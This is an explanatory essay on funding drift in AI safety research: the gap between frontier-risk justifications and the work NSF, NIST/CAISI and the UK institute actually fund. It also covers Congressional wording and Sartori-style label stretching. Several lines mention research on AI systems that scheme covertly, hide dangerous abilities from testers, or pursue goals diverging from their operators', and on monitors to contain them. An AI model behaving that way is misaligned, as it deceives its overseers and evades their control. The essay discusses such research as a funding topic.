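# Broad labels and drift in AI safety research funding

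## What funding drift is and how a research grant is made

Funders of AI safety research sometimes justify their spending on the grounds that the most advanced AI systems could cause severe harm. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to a research programme of the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and filed it under potential risks from advanced AI. One award that NSF announced under the programme paid for stress tests of self-driving software at the University of Virginia.

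Drift is a gap between the risk someone cites to justify funding and the work the funding pays for. The Virginia project may not be a case of drift, even though it looks like one. NSF had its own, broader reasons for the programme, and a project on self-driving cars fit well within them. Deciding such cases requires a few definitions and a working knowledge of how grants are made.

### Frontier risk, trustworthy AI and conventional work

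Frontier risk is the possibility of catastrophic harm from the most capable AI systems, through misuse, loss of control or large-scale failure. The term is narrower than "emerging risks" in the International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment written with guidance from more than 100 independent experts. CADE's summary, *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, links emerging risks to the most capable systems, and its examples include scams, blackmail and fake intimate images. IISD's summary, *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, lists biological and chemical risks and possible loss of control alongside effects on the labour market. A model that helps a novice make a pathogen poses frontier risk, while one that writes convincing scam messages is harmful but ordinarily falls outside the term.

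Trustworthy AI is an official umbrella label covering safety, reliability, security, transparency, explainability, privacy and fairness. An influential definition comes from the US standards body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose risk management framework sets out seven characteristics of trustworthy AI in the chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023).

| Characteristic | What NIST means by it |
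|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | The system meets the requirements of its intended use, and performs without failure for a given time under given conditions |
| Safe | Under defined conditions, it does not endanger life, health, property or the environment |
| Secure and resilient | It keeps out unauthorised users, withstands attacks and unexpected events, and degrades gracefully when it must |
| Accountable and transparent | People who interact with it can get information about the system and its outputs |
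| Explainable and interpretable | People can learn how it works, and what its output means given its purpose |
| Privacy-enhanced | It helps to safeguard human autonomy, identity and dignity, for example by limiting observation |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | Its developers address harmful bias and discrimination |

NIST treats the first characteristic as necessary for trustworthiness and warns that the seven can conflict with one another. For instance, a technique that protects privacy may reduce accuracy when data are sparse. The agency is now revising the framework.

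None of the seven depends on how capable a system is. Under the safety heading, NIST gives the highest priority to risks of death or serious injury, but car software can pose such risks as easily as a frontier model can. NIST also advises developers to draw on safety work in transportation and healthcare. The Virginia project therefore fits the label easily.

Broad labels can also cover research on frontier risk. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda whose writing was led by Casper and Mindermann, has a subtitle that refers to a "trustworthy, reliable and secure AI ecosystem". Its policy areas include loss of control, biological and chemical weapons, child safety, mental health and consumer protection. These areas have different needs from a research funder. On child safety, for example, the contributors judge the science comparatively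 mature and see standardisation and adoption as the main obstacles. A reader cannot tell from such a heading alone whether a grant directly addresses frontier risk or has nothing to do with it.

Conventional work is research that an established field was already doing and would probably have proposed without the new money. An analyst can only estimate whether a project meets this definition, because no one can observe what the field would have proposed without that money. Engineers who test self-driving cars would probably have kept testing them. It is harder to say the same of Apollo Research's project in Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Apollo, an evaluation group, is to build monitors for "scheming", in which frontier AI agents covertly pursue aims that their developers did not intend.

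A "conventional" project can still be good research and relevant to frontier risk. Statisticians might have developed a better method for spotting unfamiliar data anyway, and that method might still help make a frontier model safer. Whether a project would have happened anyway is a separate question from whether it bears on frontier risk, and much confusion comes from using evidence about one to answer the other.

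### From appropriation to publication

American agencies review proposals in different ways, but most use some form of peer review, according to policy news from the American Institute of Physics (AIP). NSF is a convenient model because it documents its procedure in detail.

Funding begins with an appropriation, the law by which Congress gives an agency money to spend. An authorisation is a separate law that sets up a programme or assigns a duty, and it may provide no funds. In *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation*, Widder (2026) complains of authorisation bills that "loaded the agency with obligations and never sent the money". Even a strongly worded passage about AI risk in an authorisation bill may therefore come with no money. At a private foundation, the equivalent of an appropriation is a decision by the donors or the board.

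In programme design, agency staff turn a sum of money and a purpose into grants researchers can apply for, by settling the theme, the size and number of awards, and any outside partners. This can be slow. Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, the programme that paid for the Virginia project, came after a year of negotiation, according to *USD20 million in NSF grants for safety research*, a post announcing the programme on the online forum LessWrong.

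Staff then publish a solicitation, a call for proposals that states the scope, exclusions and review criteria. Applicants have at least 90 days to respond. The solicitation then serves as the working statement of purpose, because applicants and reviewers read it but may never learn what an official told Congress or what a donor intended.

Researchers submit an average of 2.3 proposals to NSF for every award they receive. The program officer, the agency employee who manages the competition, checks that each proposal follows the rules and chooses outside experts to rate it. These experts may work separately or meet as a review panel. At NSF, they apply two criteria: intellectual merit (the potential to advance knowledge) and broader impacts (the potential to benefit society). Neither mentions frontier risk, so reviewers don't have to consider it unless the solicitation adds a criterion requiring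 them to.

The panel only advises, and program officers also consider other factors, such as the variety of approaches in their portfolio, the chance of a transformational advance and the program's special objectives. A proposal can therefore fail with all "excellent" scores or win with mixed ones. The program officer recommends an award, the division director approves it, and a grants officer commits the money.

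NSF recently gave program officers more discretion over awards. In a 2025 staff memorandum, *Updates to Merit Review Processes*, the agency's leadership cut the usual minimum number of reviews from three to two and allowed program officers to recommend awards without a panel discussion. NSF had a backlog from a 43-day government shutdown and a smaller workforce, and it wanted to commit as much of its 2026 appropriation as possible by September 30. In May 2026, the White House budget office proposed giving political appointees approval power over grants. NSF planned to align its own rules with the proposal but then backed away, at least for now, according to *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now* (van Deelen, 2026).

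The last step is publication. Grantees send NSF annual reports, a final report and a short public summary of outcomes, and they publish papers in their field's journals and conferences. By this point several groups of people have interpreted the original purpose, each working mainly from what the previous group wrote. Small losses could add up. If each of the six steps after appropriation kept nine tenths of the money on its original purpose, only a little over half would still be on it at the end. This example is hypothetical, but it shows why an analyst might find considerable drift without finding anyone who made a large or careless decision.

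### Breadth, hedging and failure

Some programmes are broad by design. The synopsis of NSF's *National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research Institutes*, a call for large research centres, opens with the promise of personalised healthcare, better transportation and more effective education. An earlier $10 million centre had "trustworthy" in its name, but its stated purpose was to make machine learning more secure, according to UC San Diego's *$10M Grant from NSF Establishes Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning*. If nobody justified a programme by frontier risk, its money cannot drift from that purpose. Perhaps such programmes should do more about frontier risk, but that is a complaint about priorities, not drift.

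In August 2026, NSF released 12 calls for proposals worth over $1.5 billion for foundational research in general. It also plans to issue fewer and broader calls, according to *Washington Update*, a newsletter from FASEB, a federation of biology societies. Broader calls will presumably make it harder to tell what any particular dollar was for.

Hedging means deliberately spreading bets. A funder who does not know which research will reduce frontier risk may choose to back some familiar engineering alongside some speculative work, in case the speculative work fails. Good Ventures, a partner in Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, states at the start of *Showing grants tagged "Potential Risks from Advanced AI"* that it is open to both safe bets and high-risk, high-reward projects. Its example of a safe bet is cash transfers to very poor people, so the statement concerns its giving as a whole and is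 little guide to the mix within one AI programme. NSF has begun to use similar language. In the letter *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science* (Stone, 2026), the agency's acting head promises a more deliberate portfolio, including "Golden Tickets" that let a single reviewer champion a proposal that a panel might reject.

A hedged portfolio and a drifted one can contain exactly the same grants. The difference is that a funder who hedged chose the mix in advance. That funder should be able to produce a document, written before the awards, showing roughly how much was to go to each kind of work and why. Without such a document, anyone could describe any list of grants as diversification after the fact.

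Research can fail without funding drift. If a team spends three years trying to detect deception in frontier models and learns that its method does not work, the money still went where the funder said it would go. NSF encourages high-risk proposals, and some of them should fail. Conversely, the Virginia team could make self-driving cars much safer, and the grant could still be a case of drift if frontier risk was the justification for funding it.

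### Who justified the money, to whom and in what words

An analyst therefore has to establish a programme's justification before looking at its awards. This can be hard when backers describe the programme differently to different audiences, as they did with *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*. In the 2023 solicitation for applicants, NSF pointed to AI systems that were growing, gaining new capabilities and entering high-stakes settings such as medicine, criminal justice and finance. The failures it wanted to prevent included "competently achieving unintended objectives", a phrase that researchers worried about loss of control would recognise. Michael Littman of NSF told Federal News Network that the problem was how to build software that stays safe as it adapts to new data, and the outlet compared the programme to the safety principles behind bridges and airplanes. Open Philanthropy classed its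 grant for the programme under risks from advanced AI.

These purposes overlap but are not the same. The Virginia award fits NSF's stated reasons, but whether it fits Open Philanthropy's is at least doubtful. The programme's planned budget was $20 million, so if the $5 million grant was the whole philanthropic share, only a quarter of the money came from a funder explicitly concerned about advanced AI. Readers on LessWrong could easily miss this. One commenter compared the full $20 million with an estimate of $10 million to $50 million for global AI safety spending in 2020, and concluded that the programme was worth about a year of that spending.

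Since September 2026, the wording of a justification has been less reliable evidence in the United States. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) describes an executive order from President Trump that directs agencies to write "super intelligence" where they used to write "artificial intelligence". The updated text of a NASA explainer, *What is Super Intelligence?* (Friesen, 2024), identifies it as Executive Order 14434 of September 29. Outside government, the word usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, and a funding call that used it would once have suggested a concern with frontier risk. Now it may show only that the agency followed the order. NSF's web page about its AI funding, *Super Intelligence*, describes the agency as a major funder of "SI research" and lists its aims as discovery, workforce and economic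 competitiveness. Some agencies still write "AI", so the absence of the new term is also weak evidence.

### Four proposed mechanisms

Drift, where it occurs, has four main possible causes. The first is label stretching, in which a term widens until it no longer separates the intended work from other work. The second is conservative peer review, in which expert panels tend to prefer proposals whose methods and standards they already know. The third is the advantage of incumbent disciplines, which already have laboratories, students and experienced grant writers, and can fit their existing research to a new call before a younger field has organised itself to apply. The fourth is program officer incentives, which lead to drift if an agency rewards its staff for spending on time and for well-reviewed, much-published projects, but not for staying close to the risk that justified the money.

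Whether these mechanisms operate in AI funding, and how much money each one moves, are empirical questions. Much of the evidence comes from other sciences, and data on AI grants are easy to overinterpret. The Federation of American Scientists' *Trust Issues* draws on the titles and abstracts of 500 NSF awards from 2018 to 2022. Its analysts discarded the awards that were not about AI and estimated that 10 to 15 per cent of the AI money went mainly to interpretability, robustness, fairness or privacy. This is a useful estimate of how much went to work that fits the label, but it does not measure drift, because the analysts sorted the awards by topic and did not examine what anyone had said to obtain the money.

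## Winning the appropriation with a broad coalition

In Washington, advocates for AI safety funding usually justify it in terms much broader than frontier risk. In April 2026, 26 organisations wrote to House appropriators seeking more money for NIST and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the Biden administration founded as the AI Safety Institute. The first signatory was the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). Others included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which is concerned with catastrophic risk, and Workday, a business software company that sells products that use AI. The signatories said the funding would support American competitiveness, public trust and protection from harm, but did not mention loss of control or biological weapons.

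Coalition framing means describing one line of spending so that people with different concerns can all support it. Suppose a legislature has 100 members, split evenly among five AI issues (jobs, children, bias, China and catastrophe), and each member votes only for bills that address their own issue. A bill about catastrophe gets 20 votes, while a bill about "trustworthy AI" might get all 100, as long as nobody has to say which issue gets the money. Real legislators have mixed motives and trade votes, but bill sponsors have a similar reason to let the agency set priorities. The resulting documents are visibly broad, but the motive is mostly an inference, because sponsors seldom explain why they chose a vague word.

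### The wording from 2020 to 2025

In March 2020, three Democrats and three Republicans in the U.S. Congress introduced the *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020*. Congress later put a version of it into the annual defence bill, then overrode President Trump's veto of that bill by 322 votes to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate, according to Inside Global Tech's *Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act Signal the Importance of AI* (2021). The votes are weak evidence of support for AI research, since members were voting on the whole defence bill, but they illustrate the value of attaching a small programme to a popular bill.

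Most of the act is now in the U.S. Code under *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2020), and NIST's share of the work is under *Standards for artificial intelligence* (2020). Together they include something for nearly every group in the coalition.

| Concern | What Congress put in the act |
|---|---|
| Competition | Continued US leadership in AI research, and world leadership in "trustworthy" AI |
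| Jobs | Preparing present and future workers for AI in every sector |
| Schools | Support for AI education from kindergarten onwards |
| Bias | Standards for bias testing, outreach to civil rights groups, and advice on police use of facial recognition |
| Defence | Coordination between civilian agencies, the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies |
| Regional interests | Advice on how AI could help urban, Tribal and rural communities |
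| Severe risk from advanced AI | At most, optional NIST work on safety and control, and advice on progress toward artificial general intelligence |

Congress left "trustworthy" undefined and told NIST to establish common definitions for aspects of trustworthiness, which NIST did in its risk management framework. Congress also listed topics that NIST could study under the heading of trustworthy AI. They include safety, robustness and control, but also advanced computer chips, better-labelled data and the use of machine learning to improve other sciences. The last item is "all other areas deemed by the Director to be critical". NIST had to support standards for bias testing and develop a risk management framework, but every topic on this list was optional, so a director could legally have funded research on chips and data and none on control. Congress authorised $64 million for this work in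 2021, rising by 10 per cent a year to $93.7 million in 2025.

NSF's instructions were similarly loose. The agency was to support both research that contributes to trustworthy AI and research that applies AI to scientific discovery and social problems. Congress recognised that safety and security risks can be apparent "as early as the basic research stage", but it only asked NSF to report on options for making applicants submit an ethics or risk statement.

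According to the Federation of American Scientists, trustworthiness was already an important objective in the 2016 federal AI research plan and its 2019 update, but the 2023 revision put more stress on safety and warned that the growing number of AI models made safety work urgent. The Federation also noted that nobody had precisely defined "trustworthy AI", "safe AI", "responsible AI" or "beneficial AI". The stronger language had not yet brought a large dedicated budget. At the time, NSF's dedicated programmes on such topics came to around $20 million a year, out of nearly $800 million for AI research.

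In July 2025, the Trump administration published a strategy, *America's AI Action Plan*, that is more specific about research. It has a heading on breakthroughs in "AI Interpretability, Control, and Robustness", alongside headings on cutting red tape, protecting free speech and empowering workers. Interpretability researchers try to explain how a model reaches its outputs, control researchers try to keep a system within its operators' intentions, and robustness researchers try to make it withstand unexpected or hostile inputs. The plan calls for a programme on all three, led by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA with CAISI and NSF.

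The case for that programme is national security. DARPA's *AI Forge*, a guide for applicants, begins with warfighting and the needs of the intelligence agencies, but it also requests ways to contain AI agents whose learned goals diverge from their operators' intent, which is frontier-risk research by almost any definition. A sponsor can therefore sometimes get such work funded without mentioning catastrophe, provided the technical topics are specific enough.

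Research of this kind also seems to divide the parties less than other AI policies do. In *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan*, Americans for Responsible Innovation praised the passage on research and described many of the plan's provisions as part of an emerging bipartisan consensus. It expected more partisan conflict over the plan's limits on funding for states with "onerous" AI rules and its requirement that the government buy only "objective" language models.

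### Sums and conditions

Bipartisan support for CAISI's predecessor came with conditions. On December 14, 2023, six leaders of the House Science Committee, three from each party, wrote to NIST's director about the new AI Safety Institute (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research*, 2023). They complained that findings in AI safety were often self-referential and had not faced enough criticism from outside experts. They added that researchers disagreed about the field's scope and definitions, and objected that NIST planned to make awards to outside groups without having told the public how it would choose them.

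These are fair demands of any public funder, and an open competition would make favouritism harder. But a young field has fewer settled methods and fewer recognised experts to criticise its work. If NIST had judged quality by the standards of established disciplines, it might have moved money towards conventional work. The letter is evidence of pressure in that direction, but it doesn't show that any money moved.

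The signatories were not trying to deny the institute funding, either. Ten weeks later, three of them joined a request for an extra $10 million to set it up, which the Office of Rep. Haley Stevens announced in *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership* (2024). Two Republican and two Democratic senators had already asked for the same amount. Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers request extra $10M for NIST AI research* (2024) summarises their argument that American leadership on safety standards would shape competition over both ethical AI and market dominance.

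For fiscal 2026, Congress gave NIST about $1.85 billion. The bill passed the House by 397 to 28 and the Senate by 82 to 15, according to fedbudgetguy's budget newsletter *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (C-J-S)*. Even after the deal, two Senate summaries promoted the bill differently. In the Senate Appropriations Committee's *FY26 CJS Bill Summary and Highlights*, the Republican majority presents the NIST money as a way to maintain US leadership in fields such as quantum science and AI. The committee's *FY26 CJS Conference Bill Summary* presents the rejection of President Trump's proposed cuts as a victory and lists carbon dioxide removal ahead of AI among research areas.

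CAISI's share of the appropriation was small. Congress allotted "no less than" $55 million to NIST's AI research and measurement, and "up to" $10 million to CAISI, as quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill*. The $55 million floor is less than 60% of what Congress had authorised for NIST's AI work in 2025.

NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026) describes the administration's request to raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal 2027, while cutting NIST's laboratory programmes as a whole by about 14 per cent. The stated reasons are faster innovation, worldwide adoption of American AI and dominance over foreign competitors. Spending the whole increase on helping American firms sell AI abroad would be consistent with the request.

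In June 2026, the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill to give CAISI a permanent legal basis and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called the sum "insufficient" and proposed $100 million a year, then withdrew the amendment. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also favoured a higher figure but did not want to "undermine future progress on the bill". Babin's remark is unusually direct evidence of a backer putting the coalition first, though it concerns the amount of money, not the vagueness of its purpose.

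NSF's budget for fiscal 2027 is still unsettled. The president asked for a cut of nearly 55 per cent, and the House bill would provide $7.0 billion, about 20 per cent below the current level, according to COSSA's *FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026). In November, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released a bill that would provide $8.8 billion. The committee majority's summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, gives the same reason for the NSF money and for $1.1 billion for NIST, which is to keep the country at the forefront of AI, quantum science, manufacturing and other fields. Temporary funding expires on December 11, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

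### Breadth against accountability

The best argument for breadth is that a narrow programme may never be created, or may not outlive the government that creates it. CAISI has survived a change of president, and the administration that removed "safety" from its name now wants to more than double its budget. An office devoted only to catastrophic risk would have had fewer allies, and opponents could more easily have called it a project of the previous administration. This is one case, and nobody can know how a narrower office would have fared, but the argument is plausible.

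Breadth also attracts more money, at least nominally. The amount protected for NIST's AI work in 2026 was five and a half times the most CAISI could receive. A broad programme can therefore do more about frontier risk than a narrow one if it is large enough to offset the smaller share spent on that risk. So far, though, the coalition has not won much for CAISI, the office closest to the problem. CAISI's ceiling for 2026 was the same $10 million that the senators had requested two years earlier.

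A broad coalition can increase exposure to partisan disputes as well as reduce it. Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan have drafted a larger package that would write CAISI into law alongside other existing programmes. It would also override many state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Members who want states to regulate AI may oppose the package even if they support CAISI.

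The argument for a narrow label is that it lets Congress check what its money achieved. If Congress funds research to find out whether a frontier model can conceal dangerous abilities from its testers, it can ask three years later whether anyone has a method that works. Progress toward leadership in trustworthy AI is harder to check, because almost any good AI paper contributes to it. The 2020 act requires an annual report on spending by six departments and agencies, but the report doesn't show how much went to the most severe risks.

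Broad promises also make the agency answerable to more people. A member of Congress who voted for workforce training and bias testing could reasonably object if NIST spent everything on loss of control. When a coalition has openly agreed to fund several things, conventional work may be part of that agreement. A charge of drift is stronger when a sponsor cited catastrophe to win support and then accepted a text that allowed the money to go elsewhere.

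### Protecting a sum inside a broad bill

A sponsor could keep the broad bill and reserve part of the money for research on frontier risk. The bill would still fund something each member of the coalition wants, and Congress would have one smaller sum to track closely.

The 2026 language for NIST comes close to this but sets a minimum for the wrong part. It provides "no less than" a set amount for the general AI line but only "up to" a set amount for CAISI, so NIST could have given CAISI $1 million and stayed within both limits. The wording appears in Congress's explanation of the bill, which agencies usually follow but which generally lacks the force of law.

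Congress set a firm spending minimum elsewhere in the same agreement. Federal Budget IQ reports that Congress gave $175 million to the Hollings Manufacturing Extension Partnership, a network of centres that advise manufacturers, and required at least 85 per cent of it, almost $149 million, to go directly to the centres. Congress also barred any reduction in the number of active centres.

A percentage would suit AI safety, too. Obernolte withdrew his amendment partly because nobody yet knew how much CAISI needed, but Congress can set a share before it knows the total. If it had reserved 30 per cent of NIST's AI line for frontier risk, the 2026 floor would have guaranteed at least $16.5 million.

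Reserving money for a purpose makes it easier for opponents to find and cut, and an agency may treat the minimum as all it needs to spend. The purpose must also be narrow enough to exclude other kinds of AI work. Congress gave CAISI its money "to advance AI research, standards, and testing", so even a guaranteed $10 million could have gone entirely to accuracy tests for customer service chatbots.

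## Defining the label in funding documents

Reserving money for "AI safety" achieves little if an agency can count almost any AI research as safety research. In *Concept Misformation in Comparative Politics*, the classic account of such label stretching, Sartori (1970) argued that political scientists who had begun to compare governments all over the world were stretching Western concepts to fit them. They covered more countries but said less about each, and less precisely.

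### How a label stretches

In logic, a word's extension is the set of things it applies to, and its intension is the set of properties a thing must have to qualify. A scholar can cover more cases in two ways. One is to drop a property openly and use a broader term. "Civil service", for example, only makes sense where there is a modern state. A scholar who drops that condition can speak of "administration", and one who drops still more can speak of "staff", which fits almost any society. Each term is broader than the last but still precise, because the remaining properties are clear. The other way, which Sartori called conceptual stretching, is to keep the old word, apply it to new cases and let its properties blur.

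A funder could widen "AI safety" openly in three steps.

| What the research aims to prevent | Property dropped | A project that now qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic harm from the most capable AI systems | None | Finding out whether a frontier model hides dangerous abilities from its testers |
| Catastrophic harm from any AI system | "Most capable" | Checking a simple AI controller at a chemical plant |
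| Any harm from any AI system | "Catastrophic" | Reducing bias in hiring software |
| Any lack of reliability, security, fairness and so on ("trustworthy AI") | "Harm" | Making a translation system more accurate |

All four definitions are usable. Even the fourth excludes some AI research, such as a project to make models cheaper to run. Someone stretches the label "AI safety" when they use the first definition to raise money and the fourth to decide how to spend it. A funder who announces the fourth definition and then pays for better translation is using the label consistently.

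Sartori argued that people who use a very broad concept must at least be able to say what it is not. His example of failure was "group" in 1950s political science. Theorists never explained what would not count as a group, so researchers relied on their own intuitions, and their findings had little to do with the theory. The list of trustworthy AI topics that Congress gave NIST in 2020 has the same fault, because its last item is any other area the director considers critical. Researchers who apply for funding under such a list will probably rely on the habits of their own disciplines.

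Vague concepts also make records inaccurate. Sartori compared concepts to containers for data, and warned that a container that doesn't discriminate well will collect the wrong facts. If an agency files translation research under "safety", its later reports will overstate its safety spending, and a legislator who reads them may conclude that the field has enough money.

This is an argument about logic, and Sartori had scholars in mind, not funders. It explains how funding could shift while the label stays the same, but it isn't evidence of how often that happens.

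### What broad labels do for a field

Broad labels can also be useful. In *Umbrella Terms as Mediators in the Governance of emerging Science and Technology*, Rip and Voß (2013) studied "nanotechnology" and "sustainability research", two labels that link many kinds of research to a promise to society. They found that such labels help scientists raise money and later give politicians a way to insist that the scientists deliver something relevant.

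In the 1990s, many scientists who worked at very small scales were content to call their work materials science or chemistry. In 2000, President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative. Other countries joined a funding race, research centres put "nanotechnology" in their names, and scientists used the word more often in their proposals. Publishers had launched 18 nanotechnology journals by 1998 and 165 by 2010.

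At first, funders gave money for nanotechnology somewhat indiscriminately, and scientists could pursue their own interests. Pressure for relevance came in the late 2000s. A Dutch research consortium that ran from 2003 to 2010 described its themes as basic research with some possible applications. Its successor had to connect much of its work to energy, water, health and food, and politicians pressed it to spend 15 per cent of its budget on research related to the risks of nanotechnology.

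The label "nanotechnology" was partly productive, but not for everyone. Eric Drexler, one of its early promoters, envisioned "molecular manufacturing", or building things molecule by molecule. Once there was serious money, mainstream researchers dismissed this vision as science fiction, and Drexler lost the struggle over what the word meant. Something similar could happen to people worried about frontier risk if they make "AI safety" popular and established disciplines then decide what it covers, though this is an inference from one case in another science. The case also suggests that pressure for research to be relevant may arrive years late and favour whatever politicians want by then, which may not be the original purpose.

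Rip and Voß describe a "grey zone" in sustainability research between dedicated new work and old work that scientists relabelled to qualify for funding. They do not estimate how much money went to each. They had worked in both fields, which gave them inside knowledge but also a stake in the labels.

### The dispute over "AI safety"

Researchers disagree about how broadly to define "AI safety". In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend the third definition in the table above, under which a project belongs to the field if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. They contrast it with a narrower usage centred on catastrophe, of which they give many examples. In one, a group that included several prominent AI researchers described the AI safety problem as the possibility that advanced AI could threaten human survival or permanently disempower humanity.

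Their first argument for the wide definition is that it explains what existing safety research has in common. Most technical work in the field consists of experiments on current models, and much of it applies to small and large harms alike. For example, a language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because it learned from text containing them.

Their second, practical argument is that funders and policymakers who want to reduce harm should judge every project by how much harm it is likely to prevent, without giving any category automatic priority. Work on catastrophe would still come first if it had the most merit, though Harding and Kirk-Giannini suspect it does not. They advise funders to be open to research that doesn't mention catastrophic risk.

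The wide definition would pass Sartori's test because it excludes research on whether an AI system's power over people is legitimate, on justice for people whom AI has already harmed, and on using AI to improve political representation.

A good definition of a field does not settle what a particular sum of money is for. Medicine covers both malaria and arthritis, but a charity that raised money for malaria should not spend it on arthritis. Judging all proposals on merit is also difficult when they address such different harms. A reviewer can see the benefit of less biased hiring software much more easily than that of a method for controlling a system that does not exist yet.

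Harding and Kirk-Giannini also object that, under the narrow usage, two papers could report similar experiments on current models, yet only the one that added a claim about future systems would count as safety research. They consider this gatekeeping. But a funder concerned with frontier risk needs to know whether results will carry over to more capable systems, and can reasonably ask. The more serious problem is that such a claim is easy to write. The wide definition has the same problem because it depends on what a project "aims" to do.

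Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, treat the tension between AI ethics and AI safety partly as a contest over funding and public attention. They compared 1,770 ethics papers from two conferences with 1,780 safety papers, most of which came from selected laboratories and researchers. The ethics papers dealt mainly with discrimination, exclusion and toxic content. Some topics were prominent on only one side, such as workplace management by algorithm in the ethics papers and self-improving AI in the safety papers. Both sides studied how to explain models, fix unreliable benchmarks and govern AI.

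Paying for safety and not for ethics may not prevent drift, because a fund could exclude every ethics paper and still support work far from frontier risk. The risks discussed most often in the safety papers included poor modelling choices, overfitting (when a model learns the quirks of its training data) and flawed benchmarks, all of which can affect a spam filter. The most common remedies were ways to make models robust. One of the two researchers sorted the papers from titles and abstracts alone, so the counts are approximate.

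### Labels that move with politics

Politicians can also change a label. On 14 February 2025, the UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. Ten days later, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle (2025), told Parliament that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focused on", namely serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He said other parts of the department would deal with bias and discrimination. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quotes critics of the change, including Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute.

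The change was mixed for work on frontier risk. The institute lost none of that work by leaving bias in ordinary software to others, since such bias was never a frontier risk. But a new criminal misuse team was to work on crime with the Home Office, and most fraud is not a frontier risk either. Money labelled "security" can drift towards everyday policing, just as money labelled "trustworthy" can drift towards fairness.

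The institute's name has not reliably indicated what it funds, though. Kyle also warned of risks from "the models themselves", and the institute went on to fund alignment, research on making AI systems do what people intend. *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams* (Griffin, 2026) reports that the institute gave £27 million to 60 such projects in a first round.

In the United States, the new name suggested a focus on adoption. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute CAISI in June 2025, he complained of "censorship and regulations" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards", according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025). NIST (2025) described the centre as industry's main government contact for testing and joint research on commercial AI. Paulo Carvao (2025) interpreted the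 change as a shift in emphasis from safety to secure innovation, but MacKenzie's post for Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, presents it as the same core mission under a new name.

Both views have some support. In March 2024, the old institute's first director described a focus on watermarking, which helps people identify AI-generated content. CAISI no longer has "safety" in its name, but its stated risks of cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons are closer to frontier risk. A taskforce that tests AI models for national security risks had also grown to more than 10 agencies by May 2026, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. But Lutnick's department also gave CAISI the job of opposing "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology, and staff doing that work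 are not testing models.

### The UK's Systemic Safety Grants

The British institute's first grant scheme covered a broad range of topics, and most of that range was public before anyone applied. Without that context, the grants look like obvious drift for an institute best known for testing frontier models. They funded projects on AI in judicial decisions and smart wearable devices, and others titled "Systemic Risk of Using AI-Generated Synthetic Data in Autonomous Vehicle Development" and "Artificial intelligence Enabled Guide for Investment Strategies".

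The first notice, the AI Safety Institute's *Systemic AI safety fast grants* (May 2024), defined the purpose of AI safety as protecting society from "present and future harms". The institute said it had concentrated on models so far and now wanted to study the systems and infrastructure around them. Computer Weekly reported that the government would also support research on AI's benefits, such as higher productivity.

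In October 2024, the UK government opened the £4 million first phase of a planned £8.5 million grant programme, offering about 20 projects up to £200,000 each. Kyle's statement in the government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely* begins with "speeding up the adoption of AI" and presents the grants as a way to build public trust. The AI Safety Institute's *Systemic AI Safety Grants* (2024), a set of answers for applicants, calls the scope "deliberately broad" and lists education, media, law and health among the sectors covered. Officials tied the work to frontier AI, but asked how society was vulnerable to it over the next two to five years.

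The AI Security Institute's *Examples of systemic AI safety projects* also describes work the institute did not want. In its misinformation example, a project to make a model's answers more factual was out of scope, while one to help people trust legitimate content was in scope. The institute added that it was less interested in highly advanced capabilities that might take much longer than five years to arrive. It thereby openly gave low priority to some of the work that matters most to people worried about loss of control.

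The AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* describes how the institute chose 20 projects after more than 300 teams applied. Over 150 outside reviewers cut the applications to 82, and an expert panel assessed that shortlist before the institute made the final selection. Judging by their titles, most of the 20 projects fit the call, which listed transport, finance and law among its suggested sectors. Six of the titles mention AI agents, and at least one of those projects, on certifying the safety of agents that operate computers, could plausibly help with frontier risk.

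"AI and Hard Choices: The Parity Model" may be the most doubtful fit. The institute presumably meant this project when it described improving AI decision theory so that systems make "safer and more aligned choices". That sounds like work on AI systems themselves, which the call was meant to exclude. If so, the institute strayed from its own label towards frontier risk.

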